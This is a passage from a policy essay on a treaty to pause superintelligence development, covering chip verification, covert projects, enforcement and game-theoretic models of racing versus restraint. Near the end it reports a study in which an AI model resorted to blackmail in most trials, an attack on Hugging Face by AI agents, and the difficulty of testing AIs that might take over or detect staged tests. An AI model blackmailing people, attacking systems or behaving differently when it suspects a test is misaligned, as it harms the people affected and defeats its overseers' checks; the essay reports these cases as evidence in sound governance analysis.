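4. Computers in the room check the records against the hashes and repeat some of the calculations. They then release only an answer in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the work was permitted.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that neither country has to trust a chip the other made, because each can repeat and cross-check the work on its own equipment.

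Random checks are good at catching large violations. If 1% of the records contain forbidden work, a random sample of 500 has less than a 1% chance of missing all of it. If only 0.1% do, the chance rises to about 61%. A big training run would be hard to hide from such checks, but a small experiment with a new algorithm might not be.

The components of network taps are already on sale. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, puts their cost at 0.2% to 1.5% of the price of a data center, but engineers still have to make the taps secure and fit them into a working system. *Introducing Plan A* expects the necessary monitoring equipment to take one to two years. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, could eventually replace the secure room, but they are not ready for work on this scale. Harack,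 Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, examined how states could check five families of possible agreements. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is hopeful that new tools will let states verify such agreements without exposing their secrets.

Governments that could not wait for the equipment could put inspectors inside the AI companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes using the companies' existing monitoring systems to give inspectors access to code and records of chip activity. The inspectors could then enforce fairly precise rules, including a ban on AI systems that do AI research by themselves. American and Chinese companies would each have to open their work to auditors from the other country. AI Frontiers argues that this might not leak much more than spies already steal. That is plausible,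 but it probably would not reassure the companies.

Governments could also use the same equipment for mass surveillance. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that governments would have physical access to nearly everything people and businesses ask an AI. Plan A reserves a tiny share of computing power for services that keep no record of their users' questions, but the critique points out that either government could drop this protection without breaking the main bargain. One of the plan's authors replied that the share could be much larger, and that racing would threaten privacy even more. That may be true, but this safeguard is likely to be the first one dropped, because neither government needs it for its own security.

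### How much could a cheater hide?

The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is equal to 1.5 million H100s. These figures, quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, don't account for the chance that somebody discovers the diverted chips afterward.

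How long such a project would need depends on how fast research goes with fewer chips. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that ten times more computing power makes research three times faster, and ten times less makes it three times slower. Suppose the open projects have 100 million H100-equivalents and, at full speed, would reach superintelligence in one year. A hidden project with h million would then need

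(100 ÷ h)^0.477 years,

where 0.477 is the logarithm of 3 in base 10. With 1.5 million chips, that is 7.4 years.

The table shows how this changes if newly published algorithms triple every chip's productivity each year, or if the agreement comes when superintelligence is only three months away.

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | One year away, same algorithms | One year away, improving algorithms | Three months away, same algorithms |
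|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 12.5 years | 3.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 million | 7.4 years | 3.0 years | 1.9 years |
| 5 million | 4.2 years | 2.2 years | 1.0 year |

The AI Futures Project's own calculation is more detailed and gives a hidden project more than ten years, according to *Introducing Plan A*.

The other countries have to discover the project early enough to respond. Suppose they need a year, either to shut it down or to restart their own projects and overtake it. If the project has 1.5 million hidden chips, they have to discover it within about 6.4 years in the first case, two years in the second and ten months in the third. If intelligence agencies have a 50% chance of finding it in any given year, the chance that they find it too late is about 1%, 25% and 55% respectively.

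An even chance of detection each year may be too pessimistic. A million and a half actual H100s would use around two gigawatts of electricity, as much as two large nuclear reactors produce, although newer chips would need less. The staff would also have to keep the secret for years. Still, the timing of the agreement seems to matter more than perfect inspections. *Additional research for Plan A* similarly considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has taken over much of AI research.

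### Better algorithms and a growing stock of chips

Better algorithms would weaken a cap on computing power, as they would weaken MAIM. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, too little to require monitoring under MIRI's draft. A single breakthrough can also save as much computation as several ordinary improvements. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

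Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. MIRI proposes banning the research. Plan A would let AI improve mainly through more computing power and discourage new algorithms, because a covert project could copy an algorithm but not a data center. However, it would also require companies to publish their research, so a covert project would get any breakthrough immediately. Publication makes it harder to hide a dangerous project in a registered data center but helps one hidden elsewhere.

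Letting the number of chips grow creates a different danger, because the extra chips could speed up research if the agreement collapsed. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls them "dry tinder". If the world's computing power had grown a hundredfold by then, Kokotajlo's rule implies that research would go about ten times faster than before, so a final sprint that would have taken a year could take five weeks. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests studying a version that limits chips and lets algorithms improve, which would be easier to enforce. This would leave fewer chips for a sprint but give a hidden project better algorithms every year.

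### What happens to a violator

Under MIRI's draft, a country accused of cheating has five days to respond to an inquiry. Penalties could include extra monitoring, sanctions and the loss of its chips. As a last resort, other members could carry out limited cyberattacks or military strikes on a facility that was developing superintelligence. The attacking members would have to explain their actions publicly, avoid unnecessary damage and end the attacks once the work stopped.

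The procedure has a gap in the cases that matter most, those against the United States or China. The executive council must approve short-notice inspections and confirm violations by unanimous consent, so either country could apparently block a case against itself. Enforcement would then depend on what the other was willing to do. The agreement would not replace the threat of sabotage, but it would make clear what the threat was meant to prevent, and inspectors would provide better evidence than spies can.

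Plan A tries to make the threat less likely to start a war. All new data centers would have kill switches that either government could use. Using them would leave both countries with roughly the computing power they had before the deal. If the governments did not trust the switches, the United States could build its new data centers in Mongolia and China could build its new ones in Canada, so that each side could quickly seize the other's.

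*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* and its author's follow-up comments raise two good objections. First, as under MAIM, the warning would be unclear, and might be only a disagreement among experts over whether a training method was dangerous. Second, a government might press the switch for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on AI than America's, destroying both countries' new data centers could leave China ahead.

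### Ending a pause

MIRI's draft agreement has no end date, but its members would review it every three years, and any member could leave with 12 months' notice. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems, experts agree that the methods will work for superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse. They would then prefer a single, internationally monitored project.

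This makes the pause hard to end by agreement but fairly easy to end by leaving. If the United States decided superintelligence was safe and China disagreed, China could veto any change, but the United States could give notice that it was leaving. A departing country has to cooperate while the others make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence, but a superpower that was leaving in order to build it would probably refuse.

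A longer pause is also more likely to break down. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, 36% of lasting twenty and only 8% of lasting fifty. *Introducing Plan A* treats collapse as the biggest risk of going too slowly, which is why the plan aims to finish the important research within a decade or two. At that 5% rate, a ten-year agreement would still have a 40% chance of collapsing, so the consequences of a collapse deserve as much attention as those of a deal that holds.

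The decision to resume also depends on who judges the evidence. Plan A gives no formal procedure for resolving disagreements between governments. In one episode, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that American regulators consider dangerous and Chinese regulators do not. The president calls Xi, they argue and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a mutual ban. One author defended this informal approach as much better than the present situation and invited critics to propose something better. But it would be a poor way to decide whether to build superintelligence, since the outcome could depend on which leader is tougher or more impatient.

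### Is such a treaty fanciful?

Aschenbrenner thought a ban on superintelligence would be fragile, because a secret head start of a few months might be decisive. The cheating example suggests that he is right if the agreement comes late or algorithms keep improving quickly. But if a violator would need seven years, cheating would be a bad gamble and the ban would be much less fragile than he supposed.

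Supporters also point to the record of arms control. MIRI takes its rules on data exchange and inspections from START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Its plan for monitoring chip factories draws partly on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the perimeter of certain sites. It also borrows short-notice inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention and round-the-clock cameras from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

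These treaties show that hostile states can accept intrusive inspections. They give less reason to expect that inspections will work well in a dispute or that agreements will last. No country requested a short-notice inspection during the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. START and its successor New START lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and New START expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years. MIRI also cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships until 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would withdraw.

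The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 may be the most relevant warning. It banned a whole class of weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret program. This supports the case for verification, but it also shows that a major power will sometimes cheat on a total ban for many years.

Kokotajlo prefers a comparison with the Second World War alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two governments distrusted each other, and Soviet spies were stealing atomic bomb secrets, yet their officials coordinated constantly because they had a common enemy. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials working together in much the same way. The comparison depends on both governments seeing uncontrolled AI as a threat on that scale, which neither does so far.

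Other sceptics doubt that the parties would want the deal. Plan A assumes that China will agree because it is losing the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* replies that China is confident, only about eight months behind, and ahead in batteries, robots and electricity, so it may not believe it needs the deal. Kokotajlo's team answers that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to agree. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control essential parts of the chip supply and would demand something in return. Canada and Mongolia might also object to hosting data centers placed there so that a foreign power could easily capture them.

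Advocates mostly accept that no government will sign such a treaty soon, so they propose smaller steps first. MIRI proposes starting with a promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by secure communication channels, advance notice of major training runs and joint tests of inspection methods. The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 resemble these early steps, though they do not limit AI development.

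Kokotajlo now regrets that in his team's scenario almost nothing important happens until the two countries reach a deal. He thinks the United States should regulate its companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Because Chinese developers borrow so much from American ones, he expects slower American progress to slow China too. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic about acting alone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, they estimate that somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

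## When restraint is in each state's own interest

Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty assumes that each side would gain by racing while the other holds back. Whether that is true depends on how each state values four situations: neither side races, it races alone, both race, or its rival races alone. Several researchers have modeled these values with numbers or formulas, and they disagree about which game describes the United States and China.

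### Three changes to a payoff table

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the view they reject as a table of payoffs, then change one number at a time. Each row below gives one state's payoffs, and its rival's are the same.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Rival races alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
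| Doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets 4 by racing instead of 3 by refraining if its rival refrains, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. In the bottom row, each state does best by matching the other, which makes the game a trust dilemma. Refraining gets it 5 instead of 3 if its rival refrains, and racing gets it 1 instead of 0 if its rival races.

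The dangers of a race, which get most of the attention in public debate, make a mutual race worse, but each state would still rather race. Its choice depends on whether racing alone is better for it than mutual restraint, and that changes only in the last two rows.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs, not their size. Some of their changes to the payoffs are still debatable. A state that races alone can also lose control of its AI, so this risk should arguably lower the payoff for racing alone too, which would strengthen their case. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint partly because deterrence reduces the risks, but a threat of sabotage would more naturally lower the payoff for racing alone. They also mention that extinction may be much worse than domination by the rival, but they don't pursue the point. If a mutual race were worse than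 domination, the bottom row would no longer be a trust dilemma, because refraining would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

### Putting a price on loss of control

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, replace these bare numbers with formulas. Dung is one of the co-authors. Two others work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. Their model has two states, a front-runner and a laggard, and each decides once whether to race or pause. It has five variables:

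- Δ is the capability gap, the front-runner's lead in computing power, research and other resources. It is 0 for equal rivals.
- W is the winner's advantage. At 0, losing is as good as winning, and at 1 the winner takes all.
- C is the cost of losing control, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a given lead helps.
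- s is the safety level, the chance that the winner keeps control of its AI. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, which means a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys.

A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, and loss of control costs both states C, whoever caused it. If both states make the same choice, the front-runner's chance of winning is

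P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Racing against a rival that has paused gives a boost, B = (1 − s)/σ, which raises the racer's chance from P to

P / (P + (1 − P) × e^(−B)).

State i, with safety level sᵢ, then has the following expected payoff against state j:

(chance i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + (chance i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C].

Only the winner's safety level counts in this formula. A careless state that comes second does no harm.

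Roussel and colleagues look for the values of C at which racing and pausing are equally good. Call a state's chance of losing, when both make the same choice, Q. If the rival pauses, the state should pause too when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1.

If the rival races, the state should still pause when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1.

Each formula gives one threshold per state, so there are four thresholds. These divide the possibilities into four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable, meaning that neither state could do better by changing only its own choice. In Preemption, only a mutual race is stable. In Trust, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races.

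### Two equal rivals

Take two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Racing while the rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The payoffs at three different costs of losing control are:

| C | Both pause | It races alone | Both race | Rival races alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

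At C = 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above about C = 1.6 it becomes a trust dilemma, as at C = 3. Above about C = 8.9, as at C = 10, each state does better to pause even if the other races, because a careful state still has an 18% chance of winning safely.

More luck or a smaller prize lowers both thresholds:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Only a mutual race is stable below | Each state pauses regardless above |
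|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

On the scale used for the earlier examples, where loss of control is worth 0 and a safe win 100, the rival's safe win is worth 100 × [1 − W/(1 + C)]. With σ at 0.1, a mutual pause becomes stable once a government values the rival's win at more than about 61, and pausing becomes best whatever the rival does at about 90. Both thresholds are the same for W = 1 and W = 0.7, so the result here depends on how bad defeat is compared with loss of control, rather than on the winner's advantage and the cost of losing control separately.

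With σ at 0.2, the two numbers fall to 43 and 68. An official who values the rival's rule at 30 should therefore race in all three cases in the table. One who values it at 50 should race in two of them and match the rival's choice in the other.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, σ measures how much luck affects which state wins. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins. Racing helps less when luck matters more. At σ = 0.2, it raises a state's chance of beating a paused rival only to 68%.

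A higher risk of catastrophe also has mixed effects on restraint, because in this model a state that takes more risk gains more speed. If racing carried a 30% risk instead of 15%, a mutual pause would be easier to keep, but a mutual race would be much harder to leave. The thresholds in the first case would move from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.6 and 21.

A government that would never break an agreement in order to race at full speed might still be tempted to skip a few tests. If a state could cut its safety level by one percentage point instead of fifteen, then by the same formula a mutual pause would be stable only if C were above about 3.8.

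### How much trust a pause needs

Between the two thresholds, a state should pause only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. For equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the required confidence is 79% when C is 2, 48% when C is 3 and 13% when C is 6.

So fear of losing control can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, and once it has, more fear reduces the amount of trust the two sides need. Verification increases the trust they have. At C = 2 the verification system would have to be very good, while at C = 6 even a poor one might be enough.

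### A leader and a laggard

The United States and China are probably not equally matched, so the next table varies the leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice, with W still at 1 and σ at 0.1.

| Leader's chance | Only a mutual race | A mutual race or a mutual pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Only a mutual pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
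| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 95% | Never | Never | C below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

A leader with a 95% chance of winning can pause and still win about 81% of the time, even if the laggard races. This lends some support to Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to make time for safety work. The laggard has little to lose, and racing while the leader pauses raises its chance from 5% to 19%.

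In the middle row, the leader would keep to a mutual pause if C were only 0.4, but the laggard needs a C of 2.8. If the United States is ahead, the stability of an agreement therefore depends more on how much Beijing fears losing control than on how much Washington does. American debate tends to concentrate on whether the United States would be foolish to stop, although in this model the leader's restraint is easier to secure than the laggard's.

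*Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe, and it reaches a more optimistic conclusion about laggards. In its model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up.

### A pause that still has a winner

The cautious choice that Roussel and colleagues call a moratorium resembles a careful race more than a ban lasting decades. When both states pause, one of them still goes on to build superintelligence safely and gets the winner's advantage. With W at 1, a mutual pause between equals is worth 0.5 because each state has an even chance of supremacy or subordination.

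A halt in which nobody builds superintelligence would be worth as much to a state as its present situation, h. A state that broke the halt would face no competitor and would win for certain, so its payoff would be s − (1 − s)C. The halt is stable when C is at least (s − h)/(1 − s). That threshold is 0.3 if h is 0.8, and 4.3 if h is only 0.2. A government content with the present therefore has far more reason to keep a permanent ban than one that feels poor or encircled.

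The model also assumes that pausing removes all risk. If a pause left a 5% risk, and racing gave the same boost as before, the lower threshold for equal rivals would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7. The next section considers how much a pause would actually reduce risk.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see C as higher. They cite the open letters of 2023, polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that November, and the safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence of growing concern, but the model depends on how whoever makes the decision sees C, and much of the evidence predates the second Trump administration, which rejected a slowdown in September 2026.

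### When disaster is no worse than defeat

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of an AI race, left less room for restraint. In the model, each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

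The model caps enmity at 1. At that level, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. At lower levels a disaster is worse, but never by more than the value of a safe win. The model therefore cannot represent an official who hates the idea of Chinese rule but finds extinction many times worse. This assumption is a large part of why the results are gloomy. Letting teams choose any safety level also contributes, because they can undercut each other a little at a time, and small cuts are the most tempting.

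How dangerous the race becomes depends on what the teams know. Suppose two teams are at full enmity and their capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose complete safety and there is no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33%. If both know both capabilities, it is 42%, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. More competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams that don't know any team's capability, it is 60% instead of zero.

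Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model. Their decisiveness parameter, m, measures how little luck matters and equals 1/σ in the formulas above. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads are decisive. But in their version, knowing each other's capabilities can sometimes reduce the danger. States that discover they are far apart may compete less, while those that discover they are close may cut corners. The second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. In one case they plot, with high enmity, this happens above m = 6, or below a σ of about 0.17. That threshold lies between the two values of σ in the tables above, so it is hard to say whether openness about capabilities would make a race for superintelligence safer or more dangerous.

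Their historical examples show both effects. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Sputnik, launched the same year as the boast, was a genuine public demonstration by a close rival, and it started the space race. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

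Inspections could make a breakdown of the treaty more dangerous if they reveal that the rival is complying but only weeks behind. This is another reason to prefer checks that release only an agreed answer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. A losing AI project could have a serious accident too. Each state then controls only part of the danger, so it benefits less from its own caution. In the simplest version of the model, if enmity is 0.9 and the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, the safety level that states choose falls by 45%.

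### Does one side's caution help if the other races?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, let two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

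(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

Otherwise it is a trust dilemma. If coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20 and x is 20%, the left side is 0.3 × 80 = 24, so mutual restraint is stable if the expected loss is above 24.

But no country in this model should hold back while its rival accelerates, however large c is. It would suffer all of c anyway, so holding back would only give up the prize. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a cautious state reduces the danger because it might win, and a winner's caution protects everybody. Which model is more realistic depends on whether a careful winner could stop others from building dangerous AI. If it could, its caution would be worth a great deal. If a reckless laggard could still release an uncontrolled system, the winner's caution would be worth much less.

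Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that a race is under way and the rival will accelerate regardless. It reaches the bleakest conclusion, that a larger shared catastrophe gives a state no more reason to wait. In a simplified example, whoever deploys AGI first runs a 20% risk of a catastrophe in which everyone loses D. If there is no catastrophe, the first to deploy gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Deploying first is therefore worth 80 − 0.2D, and waiting for the rival to deploy is worth −0.2D. The difference is 80 however large D is.

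Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational states deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. He finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, and he expects that smaller disasters would not slow the race. He also answers a question that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open, which is what to do if the rival is certain to race.

But the cancellation is exact only if waiting affects neither the rival nor the risk. Suppose waiting brings a 30% chance that the rival also holds back, an outcome worth 50 to each. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 0.2D = 15 − 0.14D, which is better than deploying if D exceeds about 1,080, or eleven times the value of winning. Someone who thinks extinction is a hundred times as bad as victory is good should wait even if the rival is much less likely to follow.

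Tan's two suggested remedies are to make developers liable for the harm they cause and to share the winner's prize. Liability might work on companies, but nobody could collect damages from a superpower. A promise to share the benefits, like the one in Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China, would reduce the advantage of coming first, but only if the rival believed it.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

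*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026 by a philosophy teacher, uses the simplest model of all. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes, and both sides get 0. Winning is worth W, which here means the whole payoff, and losing is equally bad. Whoever builds it has a chance q of losing control, which gives everyone a payoff of −D. A side that builds alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD. Mutual restraint is stable if this is below zero, that is, if

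q > W/(W + D).

If doom is only as bad as winning is good, restraint is in a state's own interest only when the chance of doom is above 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, 10% is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The post uses this arithmetic to answer the claim that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well over 50%. That claim is true only for people who think doom is no worse than winning is good. One reader objected that some people might think this, since a winner could use the resources of the universe for whatever it values.

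This threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose, whereas in the model of Roussel and colleagues a larger winner's advantage makes restraint harder. The results differ because the two use "pause" differently. When both states pause in the blog post, nobody builds superintelligence and so nobody can lose, but in Roussel and colleagues' model one of them still wins.

However, the post dismisses the fear of losing too quickly. That fear raises the amount of trust needed, though it cannot turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 20% chance of happening, a state should pause if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is also three times as bad as winning is good, the state needs to be 62% sure.

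This post and the RAND report both have titles that are more definite than their results. Each finds a prisoner's dilemma when the expected cost of disaster is low and a trust dilemma when it is high. People who call the race a prisoner's dilemma are therefore making a claim about probabilities and values, even if they present it as a matter of logic. Someone who puts the risk of disaster at 15% and considers extinction many times worse than defeat should not call it one, unless they think a rival could cheat in small steps or that superintelligence is so valuable that the present matters little by comparison.

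### Repeated choices

States can watch each other and change course over time, which can make restraint easier. In a repeated version of the RAND model, the countries choose in each round, and AGI may arrive before the next. Suppose they agree to keep to the baseline pace, and both will accelerate permanently if either breaks the agreement. A country that cheats then gets a head start for only one round, and gains from it only if AGI arrives in that round.

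If faster and slower development earn the same before AGI arrives, the cost needed to sustain restraint is the one-shot figure multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. In the example above, that lowers it from 24 to 2.4 if the chance is 10%, but only to 12 if it is 50%. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI seems distant. A round lasts as long as it takes to notice cheating, so slow detection makes restraint harder, just as a short time to AGI does. Faster development may also earn more before AGI arrives, which would make restraint harder too.

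*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, finds that repetition makes matters worse. The players in its model can sabotage each other, and they end up doing so even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. The prospect of "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes adds to the instability. Cooperation in support of nonproliferation becomes possible once the model includes accumulating dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI. Repeated choices are therefore not enough to produce restraint, which also depends on what states can do to each other between rounds.

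Besides racing or pausing, states could trade. *The IAEA Solution* describes a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each is better off keeping the deal, so nobody has to enforce it. When the rewards for being ahead are high, this works only for some sizes of gap between the leader and the laggard.

### Governments that see different games

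Most of these models treat a country as a single player with one set of interests. In practice, a president faces an election every four years, and American companies are also racing one another. The five-team example suggests that the extra competitors increase the danger.

In the models by Roussel and colleagues and by RAND, both governments also hold the same view of the danger. Suppose instead that two equal rivals disagree, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before. Washington rates the harm from losing control at 1 and Beijing rates it at 5. Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing would join a mutual pause, but because it expects Washington to race, its best choice is to race too. Even perfect inspections would not help, because they would only confirm Beijing's expectation. Restraint would become possible if Washington rated the harm above 1.6.

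## The chance of losing control and what extra time buys

The case for slowing down depends largely on how much a delay would reduce the chance of losing control of superintelligence. If the chance is 40% however slowly anyone builds it, that might be a good reason never to build it, but building it more slowly would gain little beyond the extra years people would have first. If the chance is 10% in a race and 2% after a ten-year slowdown, the case for slowing down is much stronger, even though the danger is smaller, because the slowdown lowers the chance by eight percentage points.

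Ranking the paths therefore requires estimating how likely loss of control is and how much a slower pace would reduce that likelihood. Most public argument is about how likely it is, and there is less evidence about what a slower pace would do.

### What researchers expect

The best-known survey dates from autumn 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and gave different groups different wordings of the cause:

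| Cause named in the question | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

The last row comes closest to loss of control, and its figures are oddly high. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Different people answered each version, but the gap between the means is probably too large to be due to chance. The wording seems to have affected the answers, so none of these figures should be treated as precise.

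Respondents also disagreed widely. Depending on how the question was worded, between 41% and 51% gave a probability of at least 10%. An official willing to accept a 10% risk would race if they used the median answer in the first row, but hold back if they used the mean. The mean is probably better for an expected-value calculation, because it gives weight to the minority who think disaster is likely.

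Only 15% of those invited took part, and Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to core AI safety ideas. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher numbers, perhaps because learning about the subject makes people worry or because worried people choose to learn about it. Self-selection can matter a lot. When *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly different version of the question to an audience at Harvard, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%.

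The survey did not ask how the risk would change with the speed of development. Roussel and colleagues based their 15% risk for racing partly on this survey, but the figure is their own judgment. They also assume that pausing would remove all of that risk, which nothing in the survey supports.

Two of the survey's other results bear indirectly on speed. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave even odds of AI outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the median answers about extinction did not change. If researchers thought that having less time made disaster more likely, we might have expected those answers to rise. Grace and colleagues also asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. The question assumed that any change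 would affect all projects equally, so nobody needed to choose "faster" for fear of a rival, though some may have wanted the benefits sooner. This evidence is weak and three years old, but it doesn't suggest that the field is convinced a slowdown would make AI much safer.

### Evidence from current models

Tests of current AI systems give reasons for both hope and worry. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, a 2026 report on safety research, describes an example of each. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), researchers had the model o1 reason about written safety rules, and it behaved more safely when given more computing power for reasoning. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers tested whether AI agents might act like disloyal employees, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 resorted to blackmail in 79% of trials of the main scenario.

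Neither study could test a superintelligence. A model that misbehaves today can do only limited harm, but a more capable one could do more. The more important question is whether alignment training works in situations unlike those developers trained the model on.

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a different kind of evidence because it did real damage. It shows that current systems can do serious things their makers did not want, but not how often more capable systems would do so or whether anyone could still stop them.

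An AI that could actually take over is the hardest case to study, because nobody can safely give it the chance. Staging an opportunity is a poor substitute if the AI can tell that it isn't real. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that no experiment can settle how hard alignment is until capable enough systems exist, and that researchers expect most current techniques to work only up to some level of capability.

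Even well-designed tests would leave a lot of uncertainty about how dangerous a system is. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models testing by assuming that a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe fails any given test 10% of the time. Such a system would pass five tests in a row 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a system with a 20% risk and almost never for one with an 80% risk. Five passes would therefore practically rule out a risk as high as 80% but leave it unclear whether the risk was 10% or 20%, and the choice between racing and slowing down can easily depend on that difference.

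### The safety range and the capability frontier

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but doesn't write on its behalf, offers a simple model of how speed affects the danger. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays within the safety range.

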